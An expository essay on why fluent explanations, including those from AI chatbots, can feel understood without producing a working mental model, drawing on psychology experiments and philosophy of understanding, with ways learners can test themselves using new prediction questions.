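# Mistaking fluent AI explanations for understanding, and how learners can test the difference

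## Reciting an explanation and having a mental model

A person can follow an explanation, repeat it accurately, and still be unable to apply it to a case it left out. Psychologists have studied this gap for decades in people learning from textbooks and lectures. It now affects many more people, because millions learn by asking questions of AI programs called large language models (LLMs). Researchers have begun to measure how much these people learn and how well they judge their own progress. Learners can also test themselves with questions they can't answer by repeating the explanation.

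Suppose an ordinary refrigerator draws 100 watts of electrical power and takes 200 watts of heat out of its cabinet. It releases 300 watts of heat at the back, because the electrical energy ends up as heat too. Two people, Joan and Peter, know these three figures and ask a chatbot how a refrigerator works. Both get the same reply, which comes down to "a refrigerator pumps heat from a cold place to a warm one". The next day, both can explain this correctly in their own words. Then a friend asks what would happen to a sealed, insulated room if the refrigerator ran in it with its door open.

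Peter says the room would cool. Joan notices that an open cabinet is part of the room, so the room loses 200 watts at the front of the refrigerator and gains 300 at the back. She says the room gains a net 100 watts and warms.

Joan is right. The University of Illinois physics department (2014) gave the same answer, with a shorter argument, to a thirteen-year-old who sent in this question. In a perfectly insulated room, energy can come in only through the plug and none goes out, so the temperature has to rise. An older reply from the same university, *Open Refrigerator* (2007), compares the flows as Joan does. A closed refrigerator also warms the room, though more slowly, because its motor can switch off once the cabinet is cold, as Indiana Public Media's *Heating Your Kitchen With Your Refrigerator* explains.

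Peter's answer is understandable, because cold air does spill out of an open refrigerator. He predicts from a picture in which the refrigerator makes cold. The sentence he learned contained the correction, since the "warm place" it mentions is the room, but it didn't change that picture. Peter can repeat the words without ever having asked himself where the warm place is. This is recitation, which means repeating an explanation, in its own words or close to them, without being able to use it on a new case.

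The same thing can happen with an idea that has no moving parts. In *When an Explanation Feels Like Understanding* (2026), Tawnya Means, who writes about AI in education, imagines a student who has read an AI's explanation of why a fair coin is no more likely to land tails after four heads. The student then sees a bag that held five red and five blue counters until someone drew four reds and kept them out. Applying the principle from the coin, that earlier outcomes do not affect the next one, the student says the next counter is equally likely to be red or blue. But one red and five blue counters remain, so blue has five chances in six. The student quoted a correct principle without understanding that it holds for coins because tossing a coin leaves it unchanged.

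### Working models

Joan has what psychologists call a mental model, and Peter lacks one. A mental model is an inner representation of how something works that a person can use to work out what would happen. The idea is usually traced to the Scottish psychologist Kenneth Craik, who described in *The Nature of Explanation* (1943) how thought predicts events in three steps. The thinker translates an outside process into words, numbers or other symbols, reasons from those symbols to others, and then translates the result back into something that should happen in the world. An engineer can do this on paper to find out whether a bridge will hold, instead of building the bridge and sending a train over it.

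Craik proposed that the brain carries a "small-scale model" of the world, on which it can try out alternatives before acting. He pointed out that some machines already worked as models of this kind. Lord Kelvin's tide predictor, a set of pulleys on levers, looks nothing like the sea, but it combines oscillations of different frequencies, and the sum rises and falls as the water does at a given port. The machine and the tide share a pattern of relations among their parts, and Craik thought the brain represents the world in the same way.

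Joan's reasoning closely follows Craik's three steps. She turns the room into two numbers, adds them, and turns the sum back into a claim about temperature. Because she can change the numbers, she can also handle cases nobody has put to her, such as a refrigerator whose back sticks out through the wall. Craik also warned that any working model is an analogy and must break down somewhere. Joan's sum leaves out the air that was already cold when the door opened, which, according to Indiana Public Media, may cool the kitchen a little before the warming takes over. Someone who answered "cooler for a moment, then warmer" would have a better model than Joan's, and an examiner who checked the thermometer too soon might mark Peter right.

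Four decades after Craik, the psychologist Philip Johnson-Laird used the idea to explain what understanding is in *Mental Models* (1983). Farnam Street's web article *The Nature of Explanation*, which borrows Craik's title, quotes the central passages. Johnson-Laird held that to understand inflation, a proof or a divorce is to have a "working model" of it in the mind, as a clock is a model of the earth's rotation. In his view, a person who knows what causes a thing, how to influence or prevent it and how to predict its course understands it "to some extent". Understanding therefore comes in degrees, and Joan and Peter represent two of many possible levels.

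Johnson-Laird also held that a speaker who explains something gives the listener a "blueprint for the construction of a working model". A blueprint that works for one listener may be useless to another who lacks the knowledge to build from it. Peter received a sound explanation but kept it without building a model from it.

Specialists use the term more narrowly than this. According to *What are mental models?*, an overview of Johnson-Laird's theory, each model stands for a single possibility, and models are neither mental pictures nor simulations like those in a physics engine. *Reasoning about possibilities*, a later paper in the same tradition, points out that Craik himself believed people reason with verbal rules. These disputes about the format in which the mind stores a model matter less to a learner, who mainly needs to know whether anything in their head yields an answer about the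 open door.

### Memory for the text and a model of the situation

The modern theory of mental models began more than 25 years after Craik as an explanation of how people understand what they hear and read. The psychologist Walter Kintsch, working with the linguist Teun van Dijk, gave reading research the distinction that matters most here. Graesser and Zwaan describe three levels at which a reader may retain a text. The surface code is the exact wording, which most readers forget within a clause or so. The textbase is the meaning of the text's statements without their wording, plus the few inferences needed to connect them. The situation model represents what the text is about.

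In the refrigerator example, the surface code is the chatbot's exact wording. The textbase is the proposition that a refrigerator moves heat from cold to warm, which Peter knows well and can phrase in several ways. A situation model represents the refrigerator in a kitchen, taking heat from the air on one side, releasing more on the other, and connected to the wall by a cable. The chatbot's sentence didn't include the kitchen or the cable, so a reader has to add them from prior knowledge.

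This is why putting an explanation in your own words, the usual advice, is a weaker test of understanding than people hope. A paraphrase shows that the reader isn't just parroting the surface code, but a good textbase is enough to produce one. Wolfe and Bowdle (2024) note in *Textbase and situation model representations as educational constructs* that the textbase also fades faster than the situation model. Readers who test their memory right after reading therefore do so when memory of the text is easiest to mistake for understanding.

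Guerrero and Wiley (2018) showed in *Effects of text availability and reasoning processes on test performance* that different questions draw on different levels. They had 96 undergraduates each read two science passages of 650 to 1,000 words, on subjects such as volcanic eruptions, food allergies and ice ages, and answer ten multiple-choice questions on each. Five were text-based questions, such as "What is the greenhouse effect?", which a reader could answer by searching the passage for the words. The other five were inference questions, which required the reader to join information from separate parts of the passage or apply it to a new situation. Half the students took the test from memory. The other half had the passages in front of them, and the experimenters encouraged them to look.

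Having the passage raised scores on the text-based questions by 0.94 standard deviations, a very large effect, but made no detectable difference on the inference questions. Having the text amounted to remembering it perfectly, but this did not help the students say what followed from it.

The analysis counted all 192 tests as separate observations although each student sat two, which makes the statistical evidence look somewhat stronger than it is. In an earlier study that Guerrero and Wiley discuss, undergraduates who read a much easier, ninth-grade-level passage did better on both kinds of question when they could consult it. Perhaps readers who already know most of the ideas can connect them on the spot when they have the text. The difference between the two kinds of question seems to hold for material that is hard for the person reading it, which is the material people most want explained.

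In a second experiment in the same paper, researchers asked 48 students to write, without the passage in front of them, how it had helped them understand the topic. Raters sorted the answers by whether they stated a correct cause and effect. One answer in the weaker group began "The ice ages occur because of the temperature changes", which uses the subject's vocabulary but explains nothing. Students who wrote better explanations also did better on the inference questions, but not on the text-based ones. The researchers didn't assign students to write well or badly, so abler students may simply have done both better. Still, the pattern fits Kintsch's account, in which a reader can remember a text's statements without understanding how the causes and effects connect.

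Wolfe and Bowdle advise teachers that multiple-choice and fill-in questions usually suit testing the textbase, and that essays and open questions are better for testing the situation model. But Guerrero and Wiley wrote multiple-choice questions for both, so the format cannot determine which one a question tests. The same question can test one reader's understanding and another's recall, depending on whether each has already read the answer. The open refrigerator is a well-known puzzle, and a chatbot may well mention it as an aside. If a chatbot had explained it to Peter, he would have said "the room warms" as promptly as Joan, and the question would have tested his memory.

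Students with a textbook open still had to work out the inference questions, but students with a chatbot open can type the questions in and copy the answers. A test of what a person has learned from an LLM therefore has to be unaided, with no AI, notes or other help.

### Explanations on request

Companies build LLMs by training a program on a huge amount of text until it can plausibly continue almost any passage, then training it further on judgments of which answers are better. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models. Both stages favour prose that reads smoothly and seems complete. Readers can also ask in their own words and request a simpler version, so the explanation tends to be at about the right level for them.

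Much of this is good for learning. If an explanation is a blueprint, a program that redraws it for each reader, as often as the reader likes, solves a problem that Johnson-Laird thought was built into explaining. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) similarly liken AI tools to tutors on demand, but warn that the tools can take over the mental effort that learning requires. Means worries that an AI can explain, simplify and add another example before the student has examined their own reasoning, so that the student never gets stuck.

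Asking AI for explanations is already common. *Student Generative AI Survey 2026* (Stephenson and Armstrong, 2026) describes a December 2025 poll of 1,054 full-time undergraduates in the United Kingdom, in which 61% had used AI to explain concepts while preparing assessed work. This was the most common use listed. The figure was 36% two years earlier, though a different organisation ran that poll. Outside universities, the best figures come from AI companies. OpenAI's *New ways to learn math and science in ChatGPT* (March 2026) reports that 140 million people a week use ChatGPT to help them understand mathematics and science.

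### Three claims

Critics often complain that people who learn from chatbots only think they understand. This complaint combines three claims that can be true or false independently.

One claim is that readers learn little from generated explanations. Testing it requires an unaided test that includes some questions the explanation did not answer. It also requires a comparison, because readers may learn little compared with students of a good teacher but much more than people who read nothing. There is already evidence against the bluntest form of the claim. Contractor and Reyes randomly allowed or forbade AI while 211 undergraduates studied an unfamiliar topic, and the students who had it scored higher on unaided tests, both the same day and a week later. However, the experiment measured the effect of having a chatbot while reading and writing essays, and some students had it draft text for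 them, so the results don't isolate the effect of reading an explanation.

Another claim is that readers think they have learned more than they have. To test this, a researcher asks readers for a judgment of learning, an estimate of how much they have learned or how they will score, and compares it with their score. The claim is about calibration, the match between confidence and results, so it can hold even for people who learn a great deal. Someone who goes from 40% to 70% on a topic while expecting 90% has learned a lot but is badly overconfident. Psychologists have found such overconfidence without any AI involved, as in the illusion of explanatory depth, where people believe they can explain how something works until they try.

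The last claim, that readers cannot tell what they understand without a test, is easy to confuse with the claim that they are overconfident. Suppose a woman reads about refrigerators, tides and inflation, expects scores of 90, 80 and 70, and gets 70, 60 and 50. She overestimates every score by 20 points, but she still knows which subject to go back to. Now suppose a man expects 60 on all three and scores 90, 60 and 30. His estimate is exactly right on average, but he can't use it to decide what to study next, so he needs the test for that far more than she does.

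Peter is in the man's position. Until the friend brought up the open door, he had no more reason than Joan to doubt himself, since both had read the same explanation and could repeat it. Many learners seem to want a check. OpenAI's *Learning never stops* (2026) reports as many as 70 million ChatGPT conversations a week in which people test what they know, including checks for misconceptions and requests for more practice. The announcement does not separate checks that ask learners to repeat an explanation from those that ask them to apply it to a new case.

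## Whether understanding shows in the ability to predict

Joan and Peter could give the same correct explanation of a refrigerator, and the difference between them showed only when the friend asked about the open door. That test assumes that a person who understands something can say what would happen if conditions changed. Physicists, philosophers and psychologists have defended versions of this assumption, and some experiments support it. It has exceptions, because people can sometimes predict what will happen without understanding why, or understand something without being able to predict what it will do.

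### Students who knew the definitions

In *Surely You're Joking, Mr. Feynman*, the physicist Richard Feynman (1997) describes teaching a course on electricity and magnetism to future teachers in Brazil. He handed out strips of polaroid, a plastic sheet that passes only light vibrating in one direction, and had the students turn one strip against another until the most light came through. Then he asked how they could find the direction of the light that a single strip passes. Nobody knew, even after he suggested looking at the light reflected from the bay outside.

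So he asked whether they had heard of Brewster's angle. They told him that light reflected at this angle from a material with an index of refraction (a number for how strongly the material bends light) vibrates in a single direction. They knew which direction, and that the tangent of the angle equals the index.

Water has a refractive index of about 1.33, so Brewster's angle for the bay is about 53 degrees from the vertical. Light reflected at that angle vibrates horizontally, so the reflection looks darkest through a strip of polaroid that passes only vertical vibrations. The students discovered this when Feynman told them to look at the water through the polaroid and turn the strip. He concluded that they had never connected "a medium with an index" with a material such as water.

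Feynman also listened to an oral entrance exam. One candidate correctly said that light passing at an angle through a sheet of material comes out parallel to its old path but shifted sideways, and he calculated the shift. Afterwards Feynman asked him what would happen to the image of something on the table if he looked at it through a glass book and tilted the book. The candidate said the image would turn by twice the angle of the book, which is the rule for a mirror. His earlier calculation covered the case, but he did not recognise a glass book as a sheet of material.

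Feynman told these stories many years later, while arguing that Brazil taught no science at all, so they are weak evidence about Brazilian education. They do describe a recognisable failure, in which a student can connect statements to each other but not to the things they describe. However, when Feynman lectured on this in Brazil and mentioned a good physicist whom the country's own system had educated, the man stood up and said that he had studied during the war, when the professors had left, and had learned everything by reading alone. Written explanations, with nobody to question him about them, had evidently been enough for him.

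### Explanations that fit any outcome

Feynman's students had no answer, but students can also answer too readily. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and AI researcher, opens his essay *Fake Explanations* with an instructor showing physics students a square metal plate beside a hot radiator. They touch it and find the side near the radiator cool and the far side warm. When the instructor asks why, they suggest air currents or strange metals in the plate. Yudkowsky also imagines a student who stammers something about heat conduction. The real reason was that the instructor had turned the plate around before the students came in.

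Heat conduction is a real process, and a physicist would use it to work out what had happened. Yudkowsky objects that the student would have said "heat conduction" even if the near side had been warm. He thinks an explanation has content only to the extent that it leads a person to expect some results more than others, and that someone who is "equally good at explaining any outcome" knows nothing about the matter.

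Some made-up numbers show why. Suppose a physicist who knows how heat spreads is 99% sure that the near side will be warmer. A student whose phrase fits both results is in effect giving each a 50% chance. When the near side turns out cooler, the student notices nothing odd, but the physicist has seen a result she gave a 1% chance, so she looks for a cause she left out. With a few temperature readings, she could work out that somebody turned the plate a couple of minutes ago.

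Yudkowsky took the story from a collection of science jokes, and it is a little unfair to the students. They had good reason to trust the instructor. If he had asked them before they touched the plate, most would surely have said that the near side would be warmer. They had a usable model of heat but dropped it when the result contradicted it, because they felt they had to say something. Prediction tests avoid this by making people commit to an answer before they see the result.

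In a companion essay, *Guessing the Teacher's Password*, Yudkowsky traces the habit to school, where pupils earn praise for producing the right phrase. At nine he was proud of knowing that light was waves. Years later he spent three days, on and off, thinking about the wave equation, and realised that he had never known what physicists meant by a wave. He grants that "heat conduction?" can be a good first thought if the student then asks what heat conduction would lead them to expect, notices that this is the opposite of what they felt, and takes the plate's temperature or holds a match to it to see how heat moves. He worries about people who have no teacher to tell them that the phrase isn't enough. Anyone who reads an explanation alone and asks nothing further is in that position.

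### Understanding as an ability

Some philosophers arrived at a similar standard by asking what makes an explanation good. For James Woodward (1997), a good explanation shows how the thing explained would have changed under different conditions, so people can use it to answer what he calls "what if things had been different" questions. One of his examples is the electric field near a long, straight, charged wire. Its strength is proportional to the charge per metre of wire divided by the distance from the wire. Anyone who has this formula can say that the field would halve at twice the distance and double if the wire carried twice the charge.

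Understanding takes more than a correct prediction. The philosopher Wesley Salmon imagined a man who takes his wife's contraceptive pills and does not become pregnant. "People who take these pills don't get pregnant" correctly predicts the outcome. But asking what would have happened if he had stopped taking the pills shows that they made no difference, because he still would not have become pregnant.

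The Finnish philosopher Petri Ylikoski (2009), in *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding in Science*, describes people who understand something as knowing how one thing depends on another, and therefore being able to draw correct conclusions about real and imagined cases. They may show this by controlling or repairing the thing, predicting what it will do, or explaining it, and the wider the range of cases they can handle, the deeper their understanding. Ylikoski thinks a mental model may well be what gives people this ability. But we judge whether people understand by what they can do, without looking inside their heads, and we would judge the model itself faulty if it led them to wrong answers.

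In a 2016 article, the philosopher Alison Hills broke understanding why something is so into six abilities. A person who understands why an open refrigerator warms a sealed room can follow someone else's explanation and give one in their own words. They can work out the result when told the cause, and supply the cause when told the result. They can also do both for similar cases that nobody has explained to them. Peter can follow an explanation of refrigerators and paraphrase it, but he fails at the new case.

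Emily Sullivan, in *Understanding*, objects that these abilities also come with ordinary knowledge of facts, so understanding is not a special kind of know-how like being able to ride a bicycle. Morita (2024) answers that we treat knowledge and understanding differently when luck is involved. Suppose a chatbot that is wrong half the time on some topic happens to give a reader a correct explanation. We might hesitate to say that the reader knows it, since they would have believed a false one just as easily. But if they can use it on new cases, it seems odd to deny that they understand it. On either view, learners can check the same abilities, because Sullivan also counts drawing conclusions and answering questions as part of understanding.

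### An experiment with a control panel

Kieras and Bovair tested what people gain from knowing how a device works, beyond knowing how to operate it. In *The Role of a Mental Model in Learning to Operate a Device* (1983, published as a journal article in 1984), forty people learned to make a light flash on a panel of switches, buttons and lights. They learned ten procedures, two for when the device worked normally and eight for when part of it had failed.

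The panel controlled the "phaser bank", a fictional weapon from *Star Trek*. Half of the people learned the steps for operating it by rote. The other half first studied a diagram of what was supposedly inside and had to pass a quiz on it. Power ran through an energy booster into two accumulators, and a knob selected which accumulator would feed the phasers. Both groups then had identical training in the steps.

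People who knew how the device worked inside learned a procedure in 194 seconds on average, compared with 270 for the rote group. In tests on the same day and a week later, they used a correct procedure 80% of the time, compared with 67% for the rote group. Kieras and Bovair had also put pointless steps into some of the procedures, such as pressing the firing button when the booster's light stays off, which means no energy can reach the phasers. A week after training, people who knew how the device worked left out such steps in 48% of the cases where they could, and the rote group did so in 16%. To leave out a step safely, a person has to know beforehand that it will do nothing.

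In a second experiment, ten people had to work out the procedures themselves while thinking aloud. When the device first broke down, the five who knew nothing about its insides tried 47 actions on average, many of which made no sense given the diagram, such as pressing a button with the power off. The five who had studied the diagram tried about 10. But by their third run through the same breakdowns, the people without the diagram needed about 8 actions, as few as the others. The groups are tiny, but it makes sense that enough practice on a fixed set of cases would make it hard to distinguish people who know only what to press from people who know why.

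Learners benefited from knowing how the parts connected. In a follow-up, *A Simulation Model for Procedure Inference From a Mental Model*, Kieras concluded that the overall purpose of the system and the principles behind it were unimportant. Learners could work out the steps from the connections, and gained nothing from general knowledge that didn't lead to any step.

People with a good model do not always use it. In one of the breakdowns, the phasers had failed, while a light showed that the main accumulator was working. Anyone who thought about the diagram could tell that switching to the other accumulator would not help. Of those who had studied the diagram, 80% switched anyway, as did 90% of the rote group. They seem to have reduced the procedures to the rule "if it fails, try the other one" and followed it.

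People spent an average of 1,141 seconds mastering the diagram of the insides, which saved them about 760 seconds over the ten procedures. For someone who needed only those ten procedures, rote learning took less time overall.

### When reciting is enough

Kieras and Bovair point out that almost everybody can make an overseas telephone call, though almost nobody knows how the telephone system works. A good deal of useful knowledge is like this. A patient on certain statins who avoids grapefruit on a pharmacist's advice is just as well protected without knowing that the fruit blocks an enzyme that breaks the drug down. The patient couldn't work out from that advice whether to avoid marmalade made from Seville oranges, which can block the same enzyme, but could ask the pharmacist again.

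Ylikoski notes that scientists also depend on colleagues whose fields they understand only shallowly, and have to judge those colleagues by indirect signs such as reputation. Shiffrin, Stigler and Keil (2026), in *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences*, argue that scientists mostly believe they understand more than they do. One reply, *Against the Pathologization of Scientific Understanding*, criticizes Shiffrin, Stigler and Keil for treating the limits of individuals as failures of the whole system. This criticism seems right up to a point. A biologist doesn't need to be able to derive the statistical test she uses if she has a statistician to ask who can, and knows when to ask.

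Borrowed knowledge can feel like one's own. In a 2024 paper, the anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the psychologist Molly Crockett warned of this danger in scientists' use of AI. According to *Overreliance on AI Risks Illusions of Understanding That Undermine Scientific Progress*, a summary of the paper, people who belong to a community that holds knowledge collectively are liable to overrate their own share of it. Messeri and Crockett think AI tools make this worse because engineers design them to predict accurately, and an accurate prediction can satisfy a scientist who has gained no insight. It would take experiments to show whether individual readers of AI explanations do overrate what they know.

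*Illusions of Understanding from Outsourcing Thinking to LLMs* (2026) argues against relying on chatbots by comparing them with pocket calculators. Calculators may have weakened people's mental arithmetic, but the rules of arithmetic are exact and anyone can look them up, so society understands arithmetic as well as before. An LLM, by contrast, may answer the same question differently each time, its sources are hard to trace, and people delegate to it the critical thinking they would need to check its answers.

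That comparison is strongest for someone who takes a conclusion from a chatbot and uses it. It is weaker for someone who asks why ice floats, because many textbooks give the answer and the person asking is trying to do the thinking. The essay also claims that LLMs cannot think. That claim looks weaker now than when it was written, but it matters little here, because Peter would still have been wrong about the room if he had got his sentence about refrigerators from a Nobel laureate. The essay acknowledges that some uses of LLMs may not harm understanding.

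Relying on a borrowed sentence would not have harmed Peter if he had known he was doing it. He answered the friend himself because he thought he understood refrigerators, whereas the patient with the grapefruit knows she is following a rule and so asks about the marmalade.

### The feeling of understanding

Most people judge by feel whether they understand something. The philosopher J. D. Trout argued in 2002 that this feeling is a poor guide to whether an explanation is true, because people are overconfident in general. Ylikoski agrees that the feeling is fallible but thinks Trout's argument is shaky, because Trout cited no studies of how people judge explanations and psychologists had challenged the research on general overconfidence that he relied on. Ylikoski prefers narrower evidence from the psychologist Frank Keil, who found that people overrate how well they can explain how things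 work but judge their knowledge of facts and procedures quite well. Unlike Trout, Ylikoski does not want to give up the notion of understanding.

Ylikoski defends the feeling on practical grounds. Complete understanding of anything would take enormous effort, so people need some signal that they know enough to proceed. The feeling also gives them the confidence to try something, and the pleasure of satisfied curiosity is a reason to learn. *All illusions are wrong, but some are useful*, another of the 2026 replies to Shiffrin, Stigler and Keil, goes further, arguing that illusions become a problem only when scientists grow complacent and stop trying to improve their understanding.

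That exception covers a lot of ordinary learning, though. If a scientist stops investigating too soon, rivals and failed experiments can prompt her to resume, but a person who feels satisfied after reading a clear explanation of refrigerators usually moves on.

### Where prediction and understanding come apart

A prediction is better evidence of understanding than a feeling of understanding, because it can turn out wrong. But a sailor with a printed tide table can predict high water to within minutes without knowing why the sea rises, and Kelvin's tide predictor, a machine that used pulleys, was just as accurate.

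Woodward's question distinguishes the sailor from someone who understands tides. If the Moon were twice as far away, its effect on the tides would drop to an eighth, because the effect falls with the cube of the distance. The Sun's effect, now a little under half the Moon's, would then be the larger, and high water would come at roughly the same time every day instead of about fifty minutes later each day. Someone who knows what causes tides can work this out, but the sailor can't get it from a tide table. A student who has memorised the answers to five hundred physics problems is in the same position as the sailor, but will pass any exam that uses only those problems.

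This reply works in principle, but an examiner can ask only so many questions, and a long enough memorised list will contain most of what anyone thinks to ask. Similarly, practice on the same breakdowns brought Kieras and Bovair's uninstructed group level with the others. Some people also predict well by skill alone. A good cricketer runs to where the ball will land but may be very bad at explaining how he knew. Ylikoski is willing to call this tacit understanding, but adds that science requires more, since scientists have to be able to state the principles they rely on.

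People can also understand a thing without being able to predict it. When one pendulum swings from the end of another, tiny differences in how they start soon change the motion so much that no physicist can say where the lower one will be in a few minutes. An evolutionary biologist can't say which species will live in a lake a million years from now, and a historian can't rerun 1914 to test an explanation of how the war began.

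Experts who can't predict exactly what will happen still expect some outcomes and not others. A physicist knows that if she releases a set of pendulums from rest, their centre of mass will never rise above its starting height. A biologist can predict that dark moths will become rarer when soot disappears from tree trunks, because birds will find them more easily, and in Britain they did become rarer after the clean-air laws. A historian who thinks that grain exports caused a famine, rather than a bad harvest, expects the port records to show ships leaving full. These predictions are rough, or concern documents nobody has opened yet, but they can turn out to be wrong.

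The test doesn't work beyond such cases. *Scientific Misunderstanding*, also a reply to Shiffrin, Stigler and Keil, criticizes them for taking too narrow a view of explanation and tying understanding too closely to causes. Asking what would change if something were different works well for a machine, and fairly well for a mathematical proof, where one can ask which step fails without a given assumption. But someone may understand a poem even though there is nothing to predict.

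The ability to predict is strong evidence of understanding when the questions are new to the person answering, though it is not what "understanding" means. How strong the evidence is depends on how well someone without understanding would do. Suppose a person who understands refrigerators gets a warmer-or-cooler question right nine times in ten, while a person who is reciting has to guess and is right half the time. A correct answer then multiplies the odds that the person understands by 1.8, and five correct answers in a row on separate questions multiply them by about 19. A single wrong answer divides them by five.

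On these figures, Peter's mistake is stronger evidence than Joan's success, since she could have been guessing. The friend would learn more by asking her how she reached her answer, or what would happen if the back of the refrigerator stuck out through the wall.

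## Why a clear explanation feels understood

When Peter finished reading the chatbot's explanation of refrigerators, no friend was there to ask him about the open door, so he had to judge for himself whether he had understood it. He evidently decided that he had, since he asked the chatbot nothing more. People who learn by reading make this judgment every few minutes, often without noticing, and it determines whether they reread, ask another question or stop.

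Learners have to judge their own understanding indirectly, because they can't look into their own heads and see whether they have a working model of something like a refrigerator. According to the National Research Council's *Learning, Remembering, Believing* (1994), students go by subjective experience, such as the experience of comprehending a text, and may feel confident about a chapter and then do badly on a test of it.

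### Judging by cues

The psychologist Asher Koriat proposed that a judgment of learning is an inference from cues, as Wiley, George and Griffin explain in *Benefits from sketching for improving comprehension monitoring from illustrated texts* (2025). If so, the judgment's accuracy depends on how reliable the cues are.

Peter had several reasons to feel that he understood. He knew every word in "a refrigerator pumps heat from a cold place to a warm one" and followed the sentence without slowing down, which is fluency. He had lived with refrigerators all his life, so the subject felt familiar. No question occurred to him, so nothing seemed to be missing. But people usually notice a gap in their mental model only when they need the missing part, and the sentence didn't require Peter to think about the room.

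These cues are strongest while the text is in view. Koriat and Bjork (2005), in *Illusions of Competence in Monitoring One's Knowledge During Study*, argue that learners overestimate what they know because they see the question and answer together when studying but only the question when tested. To predict a test score, they have to imagine not having the answer, and people are bad at that. In one experiment the paper cites, people tapped out the rhythm of a familiar song and guessed that listeners would name it half the time. Listeners named it less than 3% of the time, because they couldn't hear the tune in the tapper's head. In another, people who had solved an anagram predicted quite well how hard others would find it, but people who could see the solution were much less accurate.

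In Koriat and Bjork's own experiment, 24 students saw 60 pairs of words for four seconds each. After each pair, they estimated the chance that they would recall the second word when shown the first. The test began about a minute after the last pair. Twenty pairs had no established association. In the others, the association was weak (about 6% of people think of the second word on hearing the first) or strong (about 56%).

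On average the students predicted they would recall 61% and recalled 58%, so they were only slightly overconfident overall. But they overestimated their recall of the unrelated pairs and underestimated it for the strongly associated ones. In an older experiment that Koriat and Bjork reanalysed, students expected to recall 29% of the unrelated pairs and recalled 19%. Almost any two words seem related when seen side by side. "Find" and "seek" look like an easy pair, but a person who sees "find" alone is more likely to think of "lose".

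Word pairs test memory, which is very different from understanding a machine, but an explanation also puts a question beside its answer. Once a reader has seen "the room warms" next to "because the back gives off more heat than the front takes in", the answer looks like something anyone would have thought of.

### Trying to explain a zipper

In 2002, Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil studied how well people think they understand machines, in the experiments that gave the illusion of explanatory depth its name. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes their procedure. The researchers taught people a seven-point scale of understanding, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding. People then rated how well they understood how 48 things work, such as zippers and can openers. Next they wrote a step-by-step causal explanation of four of them, tried a question that only someone who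 knew the mechanism could answer, and read an expert's explanation. They rated their understanding lower after writing than before.

As Ylikoski pointed out, people judged their knowledge of facts and procedures more accurately than this, and they did so for film plots too. This makes sense if people check what they know by trying to recall it. They either recall the name of a capital or they don't, but a mechanism has many levels, and someone who knows the top one can still come up with some kind of answer. *Misconceptions in Physics Explainer Videos and the Illusion of Understanding*, a 2022 experiment on physics videos, attributes the illusion to people's assumption that if they understand something at the level they can observe, they also understand the mechanism underneath.

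Ordinary English makes the confusion easier. Someone trying to pair a phone with a Bluetooth speaker may ask "How does this work?" when they want to know which button to press. According to *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing*, people may likewise confuse knowing how to operate a device with knowing how its parts make it work. Someone who uses a refrigerator every day, for example, may think they know how it cools food.

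Other people's knowledge adds to the feeling of understanding. Wilson's *Strength and Persistence of the Illusion of Explanatory Depth* describes experiments in which people read about phenomena that the researchers had invented. Participants rated their own understanding higher when told that scientists understood the phenomenon and that the explanation was easily accessible. Chatbots may have a similar effect because they give people easy access to explanations of nearly anything.

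After people try to explain one thing in writing, their ratings of how well they understand other things fall too. The usual account of Rozenblit and Keil's result, that writing exposes the gaps in what a person knows about zippers, doesn't explain this, because writing about zippers can't reveal what someone doesn't know about how snow forms. *Broad effects of shallow understanding* (Meyers, Gretton and colleagues, 2023) reports this wider fall in three experiments at the University of Waterloo in Canada. In two of them, a control group only copied out an explanation, and its ratings also fell, though by less. Some of the fall may be only a statistical effect called regression to the mean, in which people who give an unusually high first rating, partly by chance, tend to give a lower second one.

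In his doctoral thesis, *A Two-Effects Model of Explanation on Exposing the Illusion of Understanding*, Meyers (2024) reported six experiments on how explaining one thing changes people's ratings of how well they understand other things. He concluded that failing to explain something shows people the gaps in their knowledge of it and temporarily makes them feel less knowledgeable about most other things. His best evidence came from using ChatGPT to grade the explanations. The further an explanation's grade fell below its writer's first rating, the more the writer lowered that rating. Ratings for things people hadn't explained showed no such pattern.

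The thesis also makes the illusion look more fragile. Meyers found it for the plots of familiar films, where Rozenblit and Keil had found little, but not for common procedures. When he added common procedures to the list of things to rate, the illusion disappeared, even for the devices. The general loss of confidence may also last longer than he thought. Wilson had people explain six devices and rate twelve. Their ratings fell even more for the devices they hadn't explained than for the ones they had, and some of the drop remained a week later.

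A learner who tries to explain a refrigerator and can't has good reason to doubt their understanding of refrigerators, but no reason to conclude that they have also misunderstood tides. In *The Feasibility of Folk Science*, Keil (2010) still held that most people overestimate their understanding, but he added that scientists may not be so different and that science works anyway.

### Polished lectures

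A lecturer's delivery can change how easy the material feels even when the content stays the same. In 2013 the psychologist Shana Carpenter and colleagues showed students one of two short videos of an instructor explaining a scientific concept. In one the instructor stood upright, kept eye contact and spoke fluently without notes, and in the other she slumped, looked away and spoke haltingly. Students who saw the fluent version expected to remember more, but both groups remembered about the same amount.

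Later results were somewhat mixed. Toftness, Carpenter and colleagues found the result stated in their title, *Instructor fluency leads to higher confidence in learning, but not better learning*. But Wilford, Kurpad and colleagues (2020), in *Lecturer fluency can impact students' judgments of learning and actual learning performance*, found that fluent delivery could improve learning as well as confidence. Carpenter, Mickes and colleagues, in *The effect of instructor fluency on students' perceptions of instructors*, used a 22-minute lecture, which is closer to the length of a real class. Students rated the fluent performance much higher, yet were not more confident overall about their own learning. Perhaps the longer lecture gave them other signs of how much they were learning.

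The best-known study, *Measuring actual learning versus feeling of learning* (Deslauriers, McCarty et al., 2019), randomly split 149 students in a Harvard physics course into two groups for two class meetings. One group had an active class on static equilibrium and then a lecture on fluids. The other had a lecture on static equilibrium and then an active class on fluids. Both kinds of class used the same slides, handouts and worked solutions. In the lectures, the instructor solved the problems as smoothly as possible while students filled in the answers. In the active classes, students tried each problem in small groups before seeing the solution.

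At the end of each class, the students rated statements such as "I feel like I learned a great deal from this class", then took a test of 12 multiple-choice questions written by a colleague who had not seen the slides. After the active classes, students felt they had learned less than after the lectures, by 0.56 standard deviations, but they scored 0.46 standard deviations higher on the test. A gain of that size would move an average student above about two thirds of those who had the lecture.

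The researchers interviewed 17 of the students. Fifteen had found the active classes disjointed, 14 mentioned frustration and confusion, and all but one had found the lecture more enjoyable and easier to follow. Deslauriers and colleagues think the students took the struggle as a sign that they weren't learning. *Perceiving effort as poor learning* (2019) similarly suggests that when people choose how to study, effort puts them off the methods that work.

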